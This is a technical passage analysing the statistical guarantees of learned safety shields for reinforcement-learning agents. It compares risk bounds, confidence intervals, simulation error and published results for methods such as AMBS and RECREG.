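Theorem 2 in *RECREG* gives a lower bound on the probability that the shielded agent meets the limit for the whole run. The bound is one minus the sum of the model's δ and the sampling δ over all steps. If both are 0.01, the sum reaches 1 after 50 steps and the bound no longer guarantees anything. For an unlimited run, the bound is informative only if the δ values shrink quickly enough to keep the sum below 1.

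If the model is fixed, counting its δ at every step is wasteful. A run of 1,000 steps could use δ = 0.01 once for the model and 0.00001 for each batch of paths, for a total of 0.02. Counting the model at every step gives the same total only if its δ is also 0.00001, which in the grid world requires about one and a half times as many visits to each state-action pair. That increase is modest for 1,000 steps, but if the model is counted at every step of an unlimited run, no single data set is enough, because the required number of visits keeps growing.

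But RECREG's model changes slightly with every observed transition, and each version could be wrong in a new way. Counting every version is then cautious but valid, provided the bound also accounts for how the agent's behaviour determines the number of visits. The resulting bound is often very loose, because successive versions share nearly all their data. After 10,000 visits, one more visit changes an estimate by at most about 0.0001.

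A designer can reduce the number of terms by updating less often. Brorholt and colleagues normally relearn the model every 1,000 episodes, so in a run of 10,000 episodes the shield uses nine models learned from data, after an initial one that contains no information. For each learned model, one of their estimators provides intervals that are all correct with probability at least 0.9. The union bound on the probability of an error in any of the nine models is therefore 0.9, which guarantees only a 0.1 probability that all nine are correct, unless the designer divides the error probability among the updates. A confidence sequence for each transition probability would cover all updates at once.

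### Policies that exploit errors in the model

Both sums assume that an error of a given size has a given probability. This assumption can fail for an action that training selected because the model rates it highly, even if it holds for an action chosen independently of the model.

Suppose an environment contains 20 equally rewarding shortcuts, each with a true failure chance of 0.003 per step and 1,000 recorded visits. As before, each shortcut has a 0.2 probability of appearing acceptable. If the agent chose one at random, the shield would wrongly pass it 20% of the time. If a training procedure instead searches the model for a shortcut that looks acceptable, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^20 = 0.99. Each estimate is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, but the search makes it nearly certain that the agent relies on a wrong one.

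In AMBS, the search and the check use the same world model, so they share its errors. RECREG for small state spaces trains its task policy on real experience, but rejected actions have a value of zero, which steers the policy towards actions that the shield passes, including those it passes by mistake.

A bound that holds for every state-action pair at once remains valid under this kind of search. For example, the bound nα on the model error also covers a policy whose training used the model. The visit bounds are of this kind, which is part of the reason they require so much data. Confidence in a world model usually comes from tests on recorded situations, which provide little evidence about a policy that reaches other situations after further training. The tests would have to use new data from the policy that will run.

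Reading the intervals pessimistically also helps, because a rarely tried action then looks risky instead of safe. But in a simulation of aircraft avoiding a collision, Brorholt and colleagues found that a pessimistic shield could lead to less safe final policies than an optimistic one. The agent first found an imperfect route and visited it often, so the route's intervals became narrow and it looked safer than less explored alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on this route, although a safer one might have existed.

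### Choosing the lowest of several estimates

Selecting among actions also biases the sampling error. Suppose that ten actions all have a model risk of 0.08 and the limit is 0.05. A shield simulates 100 paths for each action and compares the fraction of failures with the limit. Each action has about an 18% chance of staying within the limit, with five or fewer failures, and there is an 86% chance that at least one of the ten does so. If the shield lets the agent take the action with the lowest sampled risk, that sampled risk is 0.041 on average, about half the model risk. This bias arises even though each action's estimate is correct on average, because the shield selects the lowest estimate partly for its favourable sampling error.

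The same thing happens if the agent can propose actions one at a time until one passes. Dividing δ by the number of candidates corrects for this. With ten candidates and a combined error probability of 0.01, Hoeffding's formula then requires 43% more paths per check than it would for a single check. Another option is to use the first batches only to choose an action, then test that action with a new batch. In the example, the chosen action would then pass 18% of the time, like any other action with the same risk.

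RECREG avoids selection within a step because it checks only the action that the task policy proposes. Shields that compare alternative actions in a learned model can have a related problem even with exact checking, because the action that looks safest may be the one whose risk the model underestimates most. Sampling new paths from the same model does not correct that error.

### Backup policies that nobody has checked

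The argument behind Theorem 1 in *RECREG* relies heavily on the backup policy. Before the shield passes an action, it estimates how safe the backup policy would be afterwards, so if the shield rejects the next action, that estimate already covers the backup policy's takeover. At the start of the run there is no earlier estimate, so the theorem requires the backup policy to be safe enough from every starting state. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that the policy only has to be "good enough" from these states, not the safest possible.

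In an unknown environment, however, RECREG learns the backup policy while the agent is acting. Early in training, there is no reason to think that the policy meets the condition. The policy also keeps changing after a check. A pass at step 100 is evidence about the policy at that step, but if the shield rejects an action at step 110, a newer version takes over. The newer version will usually be better, but the learning rule does not guarantee improvement in every state.

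AMBS has a more basic gap. It never estimates the backup policy's risk, so reasoning by assigning each failure to the last passed action doesn't work for it, even with a perfect world model, unlimited simulation and limits that sum to r.

A finite look-ahead is also a problem, because a 30-step check covers the backup policy only for the rest of those 30 steps. If the shield keeps rejecting actions after that, the check no longer covers the backup policy, unless the designer can show that any excessive risk appears within the first 30 steps, which RECREG assumes.

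The designer can close part of the gap by training the backup policy first, freezing it and testing it separately. If it completes 299 test runs from randomly drawn starting states without a failure, its average risk over such runs is below 0.01 with 95% confidence. This does not show that the theorem's condition holds for every starting state. The test runs also have to take place where a failure does little damage, and the 5% error probability has to be included in the total error probability for the whole claim.

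### Reading "risk at most r with confidence 1 − δ"

After all the additions, a claim about a run has two numbers. Here r is the total risk that the shield permits, including the backup policy's share, and δ is the total probability that the data, the model or any batch of paths misleads the shield. If the agent fails, either such an error has occurred, with probability at most δ, or the agent has failed although all the estimates were within their tolerances, with probability at most r. By the union bound,

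P(failure) ≤ r + δ

This probability covers the whole procedure, from collecting the data to the end of the run. A claim of "risk below one in a million with 99% confidence" has r = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01, so the sum is 0.010001. The claim therefore supports a failure probability of about one in a hundred, almost all of which comes from δ.

The sum is an upper bound, and the actual probability may be much lower, because the bound counts every misleading data set as a certain failure. In the running example, the shield wrongly passes an action with probability 0.2, but that action has a risk of 0.086. The probability that the shield wrongly passes the action and one use of it then leads to failure is about 0.017, while r + δ is 0.25. But a designer who doesn't know how large the risk is when the data are misleading can't claim less than the sum.

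To support a claim of one in a million, both numbers have to be below that, for example 0.0000005 each. Making δ that small is the easy part, but δ covers only errors in the calculation, not a missing variable in the model's state, a change in the environment or a programming mistake. Few designers could argue that the combined probability of these problems is below one in a million.

A statistician could object to adding r and δ because the sum hides the differences between them. The risk r describes what may happen during a run, whereas δ describes how often the estimation method produces a model that isn't accurate enough. Once the data have been collected, the model is either accurate enough or not, so it no longer has a 1% chance of being inaccurate. If 1,000 robots use the same learned model, failures within the permitted risk occur separately, here in about one of every thousand such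 fleets, but an error in the model may affect all 1,000 robots at once. More data can reduce δ without changing the risk the designer permits.

The objection is a good reason to report r and δ separately, but it does not make the sum wrong. Before anyone collects data, both are frequencies over repetitions of the whole procedure. A regulator deciding whether to allow such procedures in general needs to know how often they end in failure, and the guarantee supports no figure below r + δ. Once the data are in, the sum no longer gives the probability of failure for that data set. Calculating that probability requires a prior distribution over the possible environments. For example, with a uniform prior over the failure chance in the two-state chain and a record of 1,000 visits without a failure, the probability of failing at the next step is 1 in 1,002. Like r + δ, this figure combines uncertainty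 about the model with chance in the environment.

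## Ways to remove or shrink the sampling error

The term "statistical model checking" covers two procedures with different errors. In one, a program simulates paths in a learned model, and sampling error adds to the model error. In the other, somebody runs the real system many times and counts the failures. This uses no learned model, so the observed share of failures differs from the true risk p only by sampling error.

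### Running the real system

In the running example, the true failure chance is 0.003 per step, so p is 0.086 over 30 steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 real runs estimate p to within 0.05 with an error probability of 0.05. The same number of paths simulated in the learned model estimates p̂ with the same accuracy, but p̂ may be 0.030. Estimates from real runs also don't depend on a good choice of state variables. If some vehicles have worn brakes, the failure count reflects this, as long as the tested vehicles have the same mix of brakes as those in later use.

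But about 64 of the 738 runs end in a real failure, and the result holds only for one state, one first action and one policy afterwards. A shield has to assess whatever action the agent proposes next, and it can't have the agent try that action hundreds of times first. Real runs can be used to test a finished backup policy where failures do little damage, but not for checks during operation.

A program can extract more information from the same data by recording individual transitions. A step taken from state s with action a is evidence about every path that takes a in s, whatever policy the agent followed at the time.

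### Estimating every transition

Meggendorfer and colleagues call these two tasks Property-SMC and Model-SMC. Property-SMC estimates one quantity, such as the probability of reaching an unsafe state, while Model-SMC estimates every transition probability. Their example is a die that may be loaded. To estimate the probability of an even number, Property-SMC only requires counting even throws, whereas Model-SMC requires an estimate for each of the six faces. After five throws without a one, Hoeffding's inequality with an error probability of 0.1 gives an interval from 0 to 0.55 for the probability of a one.

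Small errors in transition probabilities add up over many steps, so the computed risk can still be imprecise when each probability is precise. A program can sometimes bound the risk without estimating every transition, but the practical methods that Meggendorfer and colleagues review for unlimited time all begin with Model-SMC. They put an interval around each transition probability and then compute the range of risks that these intervals allow.

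One of these methods comes from Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the computed range contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. The method works in rounds:

1. The program runs the unknown system, 10,000 times per round in the experiments, and counts the transitions.
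2. For each observed transition, it takes the recorded share and subtracts a margin of √(ln(1/δ_T)/(2N)), where N is the number of visits and δ_T is that transition's part of the error probability. The result is a lower estimate.
3. The lower estimates for one action add up to less than 1. To get an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target, the program assumes that the remaining probability always leads there. To get a lower bound, it assumes that it never does.
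4. If the two bounds for the initial state are still too far apart, the program starts another round with half the previous round's error probability. The sum over all rounds therefore stays below δ.

Suppose an action leads to the target or to a dead end with equal probability, but in five samples it has led to the target once and to the dead end four times. With δ_T = 0.1, the margin is 0.48. The dead end then has a probability of at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the range for the probability of reaching the target is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. According to Ashok and colleagues, an earlier method that estimated the value without building a model would need more than a billion steps before its first update on this example.

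This method samples only transitions of the real system and computes the rest numerically, so it adds no separate simulation error. But the number of visits can depend on the outcomes, so the guarantee requires a confidence sequence for each transition instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

The designer's prior knowledge of the system can greatly reduce the uncertainty from sampling. Ashok and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and a property for 30 minutes each. When the program was given only a minimum probability for any possible transition, the final range was narrower than 0.1 in six cases. When it was also given the number of next states for each action, the range was narrower than 0.1 in all 16. With this number, the program can detect when it has observed every next state and then assign the leftover probability to the worst of them instead of to certain failure.

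Meggendorfer and colleagues found further ways to reduce the number of samples needed. If an action has only one possible next state, that state's probability is 1 and does not have to be estimated. If it has two, one estimate determines both probabilities. If an agent can move around within a group of states indefinitely, it can reach any state in the group with probability 1, so the probabilities inside the group do not affect the best attainable result. This holds only over unlimited time, however. A shield that looks 30 steps ahead still needs the probabilities inside the group, because they determine how long the agent takes to reach a given state. Together with better intervals, such methods reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

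### Exact checking of the learned model

A shield with a small learned model can compute risk without simulation. In the 250-state grid world with four actions and four next states per action, one step of the risk recursion takes 4,000 multiplications, and 30 steps take 120,000. This produces a table of the risk of every action in every state, which the shield can use until the model or the policy changes. A single check with 738 simulated paths of 30 steps takes about 22,000 random draws and gives one approximate risk. Six such checks take more operations than computing the whole table, so there is little reason to simulate a model of this size.

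Simulation has the advantage when the table is too large to compute or store, as in the scheduling poll with twenty professors.

Exact checking does not reduce the model error. To account for that error, the designer can lower the cut-off by a fixed tolerance, as in RECREG's exact mode, or make the checker's answer depend on how much data the agent has about each transition.

### Worst-case risks from intervals

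An interval Markov decision process gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. For one failure in 1,000 visits, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.0047 per step. The 30-step risk may therefore be as high as 0.13, so a shield with a limit of 0.05 rejects the action. This is the right decision because the true risk of 0.086 is also above the limit.

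With more than two next states, the shield has to find the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals. It first gives every next state its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remainder to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. Take the drone with these estimates:

| Next state | Risk from there | Estimate | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next cell | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.80 |
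| Drift to the east | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Building | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.04 |

The point estimates give a risk of 0.0415, which is below 0.05, but the worst case gives 0.064. Repeating this calculation at each step of the recursion takes little more computation than ordinary exact checking, since the program only has to sort the next states by risk.

The drawback is that the shield also rejects some acceptable actions until the agent has collected more data. Suppose an action's true failure chance is 0.001 per step, so its 30-step risk of 0.030 is acceptable. After one failure in 1,000 visits, the shield still rejects it. The shield allows the action once the agent has recorded, for example, ten failures in 10,000 visits. The estimated failure chance is still 0.001, but the longer record lowers the bound to 0.0017 per step and the worst-case risk to just under 0.05.

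If the guarantee has to cover all intervals at once, the shield becomes even more cautious. The grid world has 4,000 transitions, so dividing an error probability of 0.05 among them leaves 0.0000125 for each. An action with no recorded failures then needs about 7,000 visits to pass, compared with 1,753 if its failure probability were the only unknown.

### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine confidence intervals with a limit on the risk of an entire run. Their method first samples every state-action pair and computes a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition. It then builds a shield from the resulting model and keeps that shield fixed while the agent learns.

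The shield keeps a risk budget, which starts at the highest acceptable risk for the run. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities within the intervals. Each next state's budget must also be at least the risk that would remain there if the agent acted as safely as possible.

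In the earlier example, an action was equally likely to lead to a safe or a dangerous state, and a budget of 0.1 was enough for 0.18 in the dangerous state and 0.02 in the safe one. If the data show only that each probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, the dangerous state may use up 0.55 · 0.18 = 0.099 of the budget, which allows only about 0.002 in the safe one. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, the dangerous state alone may use 0.108, which exceeds the budget. The agent must then randomize, choosing the action with a probability of at most about 0.9, provided that the alternative carries no risk.

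Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit for the whole run if all the intervals contain the true probabilities. The error probability of the data counts only once, as for any fixed model. They also prove that the agent loses almost no reward under the shield compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole interval model.

This does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can both enforce such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged, because the shields in that proof observe only the agent's path. Here, the agent has to commit to its budgets before the environment moves. In the example with the fair coin and a limit of 0.5, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to one state and 0 to the other before the toss. It can then choose failure only in the first state.

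The method needs enough samples from every state-action pair, including dangerous ones, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw them from a simulator. If that simulator differs from the environment in which the agent later acts, the intervals describe the simulator and not the environment. With too little data, no shield exists, because even the safest policy exceeds the limit in the worst case. In their experiments, a shield that checks point estimates exactly often breaks its limit when data are scarce.

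### Transitions that nobody has observed

The Clopper-Pearson interval for a transition the agent has never seen starts at zero, and its upper end shrinks with more visits but never reaches zero. In a model without a time limit, this makes the shield useless, because any positive chance of failure per step leads to a worst-case risk of 1. If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the program has to treat every state, including every unsafe one, as a possible result of every action.

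The usual remedy is to assume a minimum transition probability p_min. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower bounds of the transitions seen so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, there is no room for another transition with a probability of at least p_min, and the program can rule it out. (Meggendorfer and colleagues describe the same test but print the threshold as p_min. For p_min = 0.001, an action that has always led to the same state could meet that condition after three visits.)

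The test needs far more data when an action has several likely results, because each lower bound is too low by its own margin. Suppose p_min is 0.001 and the error probability per transition is 0.0000002, which is 0.05 divided among the 250,000 conceivable transitions of the grid world. The test then needs about 16,000 visits if an action always leads to the same state, but about 81 million visits if it leads to four states with equal probability.

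To decide whether a system can leave a group of states, Ashok and colleagues use a bound from Daca and colleagues, (1 − p_min)^N, that needs fewer samples. With the same numbers, about 15,400 visits bring this bound below 0.0000002, regardless of how many other next states there are.

Neither calculation protects against a wrong assumption about p_min. If the designer sets p_min to 0.01, failure is removed from the model after about 1,535 visits without one. If the true chance of failure is 0.003, about 1% of records with that many visits contain no failure, so wrongly removing it is about 50,000 times as likely as the designer intended. To choose p_min safely, the designer needs knowledge about the environment that can't be obtained from the recorded transitions.

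### Learning the intervals during training

Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the designer knows which next states each action can lead to (the transition graph), but not their probabilities. This assumption is reasonable in a grid world, where a robot can only slip into a neighbouring cell, but less so in an environment where nobody has listed the possible accidents.

Interval estimates of an action's risk narrow as the agent explores. If the risk is estimated to be between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower end and allows it. Only the robust shield can support a safety claim, but it also blocks some actions just because the agent has too little data on them.

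Brorholt and colleagues let the agent bypass the shield and pick a random action with probability 0.05 at each step. A 100-step episode contains five such steps on average, and more than 99% of these episodes contain at least one. Any guarantee the shield gives for the actions it checks therefore does not extend to a whole training episode.

The choice of intervals matters too. Of the three estimators they compare, the one with a guarantee for a finite amount of data applies Hoeffding's inequality to every transition and needs many visits. Their default uses linearly updating intervals, which combine the observed counts with a prior interval that, in their setup, is weighted as five to ten visits. These intervals converge to the true probabilities with enough visits, but they can be much too narrow before then.

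Suppose an action leads to either of two states with probability 0.5, the prior interval runs from almost 0 to 1, and the agent has taken the action 1,000 times. The resulting interval is 0.01 wide, while the recorded share of transitions to either state has a standard deviation of 0.016. The interval therefore contains the true probability about 27% of the time. A robust shield built on this interval computes a worst case over a range that probably excludes the true probability. That worst case may still be a useful precaution, but it does not give the shield a stated error probability.

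### Sampling disturbances in a known model

All the shields described so far in this section assume a finite number of states, at least for the part of the environment that matters for safety. But robots have continuous positions and speeds, and engineers often have equations that describe their motion fairly well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) starts from such equations, called the nominal model, and adds a random disturbance with a known distribution.

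When the agent proposes an action, the shield simulates that action followed by up to N steps of the backup policy, with fresh disturbances for each path. A path succeeds if it stays safe and reaches an invariant set, a set of states in which the backup policy can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For a cart that balances a pole, these states are close to standing still with the pole upright. Because the robot stays safe once it reaches the invariant set, a finite look-ahead is enough. The shield passes the action only if every path succeeds. This is the failure-free test, with 59 paths for Δ = δ = 0.05. For a guarantee over a whole run, Bastani and colleagues shrink both Δ and δ from step to step, using the same series that Goodall and Belardinelli later used in RECREG. Bastani and colleagues expect practical implementations to keep both constant, which gives a guarantee only for each step.

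The paths sample the disturbances in the nominal model, so this shield has a sampling error. It has no error from counting transitions, but the nominal model and the assumed disturbances can still be wrong. If the real floor is more slippery than the equations allow for, sampling more paths does not correct the model.

Computing time limits how strict the shield can be. Bastani and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per action on one processor for Δ = δ = 0.1, 0.39 seconds for 0.05 and 3.03 seconds for 0.01, which is about 6.6 milliseconds per path in each case. With a step limit of 0.00001 and δ = 0.01, the shield needs about 460,000 paths, which would take about 50 minutes per action at this speed. Parallel hardware would shorten this considerably, but a balancing robot has to act many times per second.

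Bastani and colleagues add that the method works for uncertain dynamics if the designer has a prior distribution over them. Each simulated path can then draw its own model, so the risk estimate includes uncertainty about the model but depends on the prior. In the two-state chain, with a uniform prior and one failure in 1,000 visits, the average 30-step risk is 0.057 instead of 0.030, which puts the action above a limit of 0.05.

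### Gaussian processes instead of simulated paths

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) chose their approach in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* mainly because of the number of paths that sampling requires. For a step limit of 0.00001 and δ = 0.01, they give this number as 46,000, but the formula they quote yields ten times as many. Their shield learns the dynamics from data with Gaussian processes, which predict the next state as a normal distribution whose spread is larger where the agent has little data.

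As in the check by Bastani and colleagues, the agent's policy takes one action and the backup policy then takes over. The shield calculates a mean and a covariance (the spread in all directions) for each future step instead of simulating paths. It then draws an ellipsoid around each mean that should contain nearly all possible states. The action passes if all the ellipsoids lie in the safe region and the last one lies in the invariant set. A stricter limit makes the ellipsoids larger but takes no additional computing time.

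The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the learned model. The predicted spread must be large enough to cover the model's error, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ under certain smoothness conditions. The distribution of future states must also stay close to normal. In general it does not, so the shield replaces the true distribution with a normal one that has the same mean and covariance.

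This approximation can miss rare outcomes, which are the ones that matter when the limit is 0.00001. Suppose 99.9% of paths end in a normal distribution around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while 0.1% slip and end at 10. The fitted normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.05, and the calculated region ends at about 4.5. If there is a wall at 5, the action passes, although the chance of hitting the wall is 0.001, a hundred times the limit. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the distributions in their test environments were broadly normal in most cases. That supports the approximation for typical outcomes, but is weaker evidence for outcomes as rare as one in 100,000.

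The size of the ellipsoids is another weakness. The shield extends them to 4.26 standard deviations, which a single normal variable exceeds with probability 0.00001. But a cart with a pole has four state variables, and a four-dimensional ellipsoid of this size leaves out about 0.11% of a normal distribution. The intended limit of 0.00001 still holds for one straight boundary at one time step, but the designer would have to add it up over all boundaries and steps. With two boundaries and 100 steps, the sum is 0.002 per check. Larger ellipsoids would correct this, but the shield would intervene more often.

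The method also requires a backup policy and an invariant set from the start, so the system can't be completely unknown. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the backup controller from the simulator's dynamics. The verified region was so small that the shield intervened at every step.

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, avoid the normal approximation by returning to intervals. They divide a continuous state space into regions, use a Gaussian process combined with a neural network to predict where each action leads, and calculate an interval for the probability of moving from one region to another. The intervals account for the learning error, the noise and the differences between states in the same region. A policy that is safe in the worst case is therefore safe in the real continuous system if the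 error bounds hold.

Those bounds require limited noise and a known limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be. The data cannot establish that limit, so it has a similar role to p_min. Smaller regions make the shield less cautious, but the number of regions grows quickly as they shrink. Dividing each of six variables into only ten parts produces a million regions.

### What each kind of shield can claim

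When a system has a few thousand states and a known transition graph, intervals with exact checking are the best choice because they take little computing time and include the model error in the result. However, the shield blocks safe actions until the agent has visited the states many times. In continuous systems with few variables, the designer can choose between many simulated paths, a normal approximation and a large number of regions. None of the replacements for simulation suits a world model that predicts images, so simulation remains the practical option there, even though the model error is hardest to bound.

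In the table, Δ is the limit for one check, r the limit for a whole run and δ the error probability.

| Kind of shield | Claim about the real environment | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Known finite model, exact checking | The risk of each passed action is at most Δ | The transition probabilities are correct |
| Known continuous model, simulated disturbances (Bastani and colleagues) | As above, except with probability δ per check; total risk at most r if the step limits shrink | The nominal model and the disturbances match the real system; the invariant set is correct |
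| Learned intervals, fixed before the run (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) | Total risk at most r, except with probability δ, counted once | Known transition graph or a correct p_min; the samples come from the environment in which the agent acts |
| Learned intervals, updated during training (Brorholt and colleagues) | With the Hoeffding intervals and a robust shield, a risk of at most Δ within the look-ahead if some action meets the limit; no claim for random exploration | Known transition graph; δ divided among the updates |
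| Intervals for a continuous system (Reed and Lahijanian) | Total risk at most r, except when an error bound fails | Limited noise; a correct limit on the irregularity of the dynamics |
| Gaussian processes without simulation (Goodall and Belardinelli) | Total risk at most r over a fixed number of steps, except with probability δ | Sufficient predicted spread; nearly normal distributions; ellipsoids large enough for all steps and boundaries; a correct invariant set |
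| Learned point estimates, exact checking | The risk of each passed action is at most Δ, except with probability δ | Enough visits to every state-action pair; a cut-off lowered by the tolerance for model error |
| Learned point estimates, simulated paths | As above, with a further error probability for each batch of paths | As above, with part of the tolerance reserved for sampling error |
| World model, simulated paths | None without a separate bound on the model error; the paths support a claim only about the world model | For a claim about the real environment, accurate predictions in every situation that the agent may reach, including the prediction of failures |

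## What experiments with learned shields have measured

Most experiments with learned shields count how often the shielded agent breaks its safety rule. This count does not estimate p, p̂ or p̃, which apply to one action followed by a fixed policy. A shielded agent is checked at every step and switches between two policies. A low count means the agent, shield and backup policy worked well together in that environment, but the shield's risk estimates may still have been poor.

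### AMBS on five Atari games

In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on Atari games with labels for unsafe events, such as losing energy in KungFuMaster or crashing the car in Enduro. They compared three agents built on DreamerV3: one without a shield, one with a Lagrangian penalty (a penalty for violations, with a weight that adjusts during training), and one with AMBS. Each agent trained once per game, for 10 million steps. The table gives the total number of violations during training.

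| Game | No shield | Lagrangian penalty | AMBS | Reduction by AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 33% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 21% |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 45% |

The best episode scores with AMBS were about as high as without a shield, or higher. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because avoiding violations also helps the agent score in these games.

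Each game was run only once, so how much the counts vary between runs is unknown. The large reductions in KungFuMaster and DoubleDunk are unlikely to be due to chance, but the one in Enduro could be. Two agents with neither a world model nor a shield, IQN and Rainbow, had 129,012 and 108,000 violations in Enduro, both fewer than AMBS.

In KungFuMaster, AMBS averaged 0.033 violations per 30 steps, so at most 3.3% of all 30-step stretches contained a violation, well below the 10% risk limit. In Enduro, the average was 0.40, so up to 40% of the stretches may have contained a crash, or fewer if one crash counts as a violation for several steps in a row. Neither average is a test of the guarantee, which is about what the task policy would do without the shield. Both averages also include early training, when the world model and the backup policy had learned very little.

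The shield also changes what the agent learns. In Seaquest, the best score was 4,860 without a shield and 145,550 with AMBS, so the two agents must have played very differently. Some of the reduction in violations may come from this difference and not from accurate checks. Goodall and Belardinelli did not compare the shield's estimates with observed failure rates, and they left tests of their theory in small state spaces to future work.

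### Safety Gym and Seaquest

In 2024, Goodall and Belardinelli moved their experiments to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the fastest route to a goal often leads through a hazard. Returns with plain AMBS varied widely. They attribute this to a conflict between the task policy, which keeps steering through the hazard, and the shield, which keeps braking. They therefore added penalties that give the task policy some information about safety, and report far fewer violations than with other safety-aware algorithms.

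For *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli reran AMBS on Safety Gym alongside the world-model version of RECREG. Both shields simulated 512 paths per check with a risk limit of 0.01. The next table shows violations per 1,000 steps, followed by the average return, with results averaged over five training runs with different random seeds. The violation figures assume that the published violation rate is the share of unsafe steps.

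| Task | No shield | Lagrangian penalty | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 56 / 22.2 | 11 / 19.1 | 3.8 / 16.7 | 5.0 / 17.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 188 / 20.6 | 34 / 12.7 | 13 / 6.4 | 21 / 7.9 |
| CarGoal1 | 84 / 17.4 | 44 / 11.2 | 5.5 / 7.3 | 3.7 / 7.6 |

Both shields prevented about nine in ten violations or more, but they also greatly reduced reward. In PointGoal2, RECREG reduced the agent's return by 62% compared with the unshielded agent, and AMBS reduced it by 69%. Goodall and Belardinelli write that RECREG had slightly more violations than AMBS in every task, but it had fewer in CarGoal1. In all three tasks the difference is smaller than its standard error, so the data do not show which shield is safer. In theory it matters whether the task policy or the backup policy continues the simulated paths, but this experiment is too small to detect an effect.

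The Seaquest tests also used five seeds. One rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. Without a shield, the agent broke this rule 5.3 times per 10,000 steps, compared with 4.4 with RECREG and 4.2 with AMBS. The difference between no shield and RECREG is only about 1.3 standard errors. According to the paper, this rule mostly describes good play, so an agent trained only for reward already follows it fairly well.

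The other rule, to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, conflicts more with scoring. Under this rule, RECREG reduced violations from 17.9 per 10,000 steps to 2.5, and AMBS to 2.0. RECREG had the highest average return under both rules, but its lead over AMBS was less than two standard errors. Training with either shield took roughly twice as long as training DreamerV3 alone.

### RECREG with known and learned models

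For small environments, RECREG has three modes. The exact mode uses the true transition probabilities, the model-based mode estimates them from counts, and the model-free mode learns the risk of each action directly, without a transition model. Goodall and Belardinelli tested them with ten seeds and measured the share of safe episodes among the last 100 of each run, so each result covers 1,000 episodes.

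They published results for the exact mode in four environments. In Media Streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty and is penalized for each fast delivery. Bridge Crossing is a slippery grid with lava. In Colour Bomb V2, under the rule used here, an agent that enters a cell marked B must reach a cell marked M and stay there for two steps, all within ten steps. In Mini Pacman, the agent must avoid a ghost while collecting food.

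| Environment | Target | Exact mode: safety | Return | Model-based mode: safety | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 ± 0.009 | −21.4 | 0.985 ± 0.006 | −22.9 |
| Bridge Crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.998 ± 0.002 | 1.00 |
| Colour Bomb V2 | 0.99 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 26.3 | 0.996 ± 0.003 | 23.2 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 ± 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.984 ± 0.005 | 0.063 |

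In Media Streaming, the learned model gave a higher safety rate than the true model. This doesn't show that the learned model was better, because a shield that overestimates risk rejects more actions, which can make the agent safer but usually lowers its return. Safety rates alone therefore cannot distinguish an accurate shield from a needlessly strict one.

In Mini Pacman, the agent almost always collected the food when it had a known model. With a learned model, it did so in only about 6% of episodes, and its safety rate was still slightly below the target. The environment has 8,124 states and five actions, so there are more than 40,000 state-action pairs to learn. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute deviations in larger state spaces to difficulties with estimation or exploration. But the two modes also differ in other ways. The exact mode, which uses the known model, computes its backup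 policy in advance, while the model-based mode learns one during training and also simulates paths. The results do not show how much each of these factors contributed.

The RECREG paper reports that the method reached the required safety in almost all cases. In five of the nine tests, the model-based mode's average safety rate was at or above the target printed in the results tables. For the three Colour Bomb V2 tests, the tables give a target of 0.99, while the description of the environment gives 0.975. The lower target fits the model-free results of 0.978 to 0.980 better. With that target, the model-based mode reached the required average in six of the nine tests and the model-free mode in eight. The model-free mode missed by a large margin in Mini Pacman, where its safety rate was 0.894.

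### How many paths the model-based mode simulated

According to the appendix of *RECREG*, the model-based mode used statistical checking with 8,124 paths, a tolerance of 0.0005 and an error probability of 0.0001. By the paper's own formula, that tolerance and error probability require

2 · ln(2/0.0001) / 0.0005² ≈ 79 million paths

The listed number, 8,124, may be a mistake, because it is also the number of states in Mini Pacman, and a speed test in the same appendix used 10,000 paths. Either number is thousands of times too small for the guarantee.

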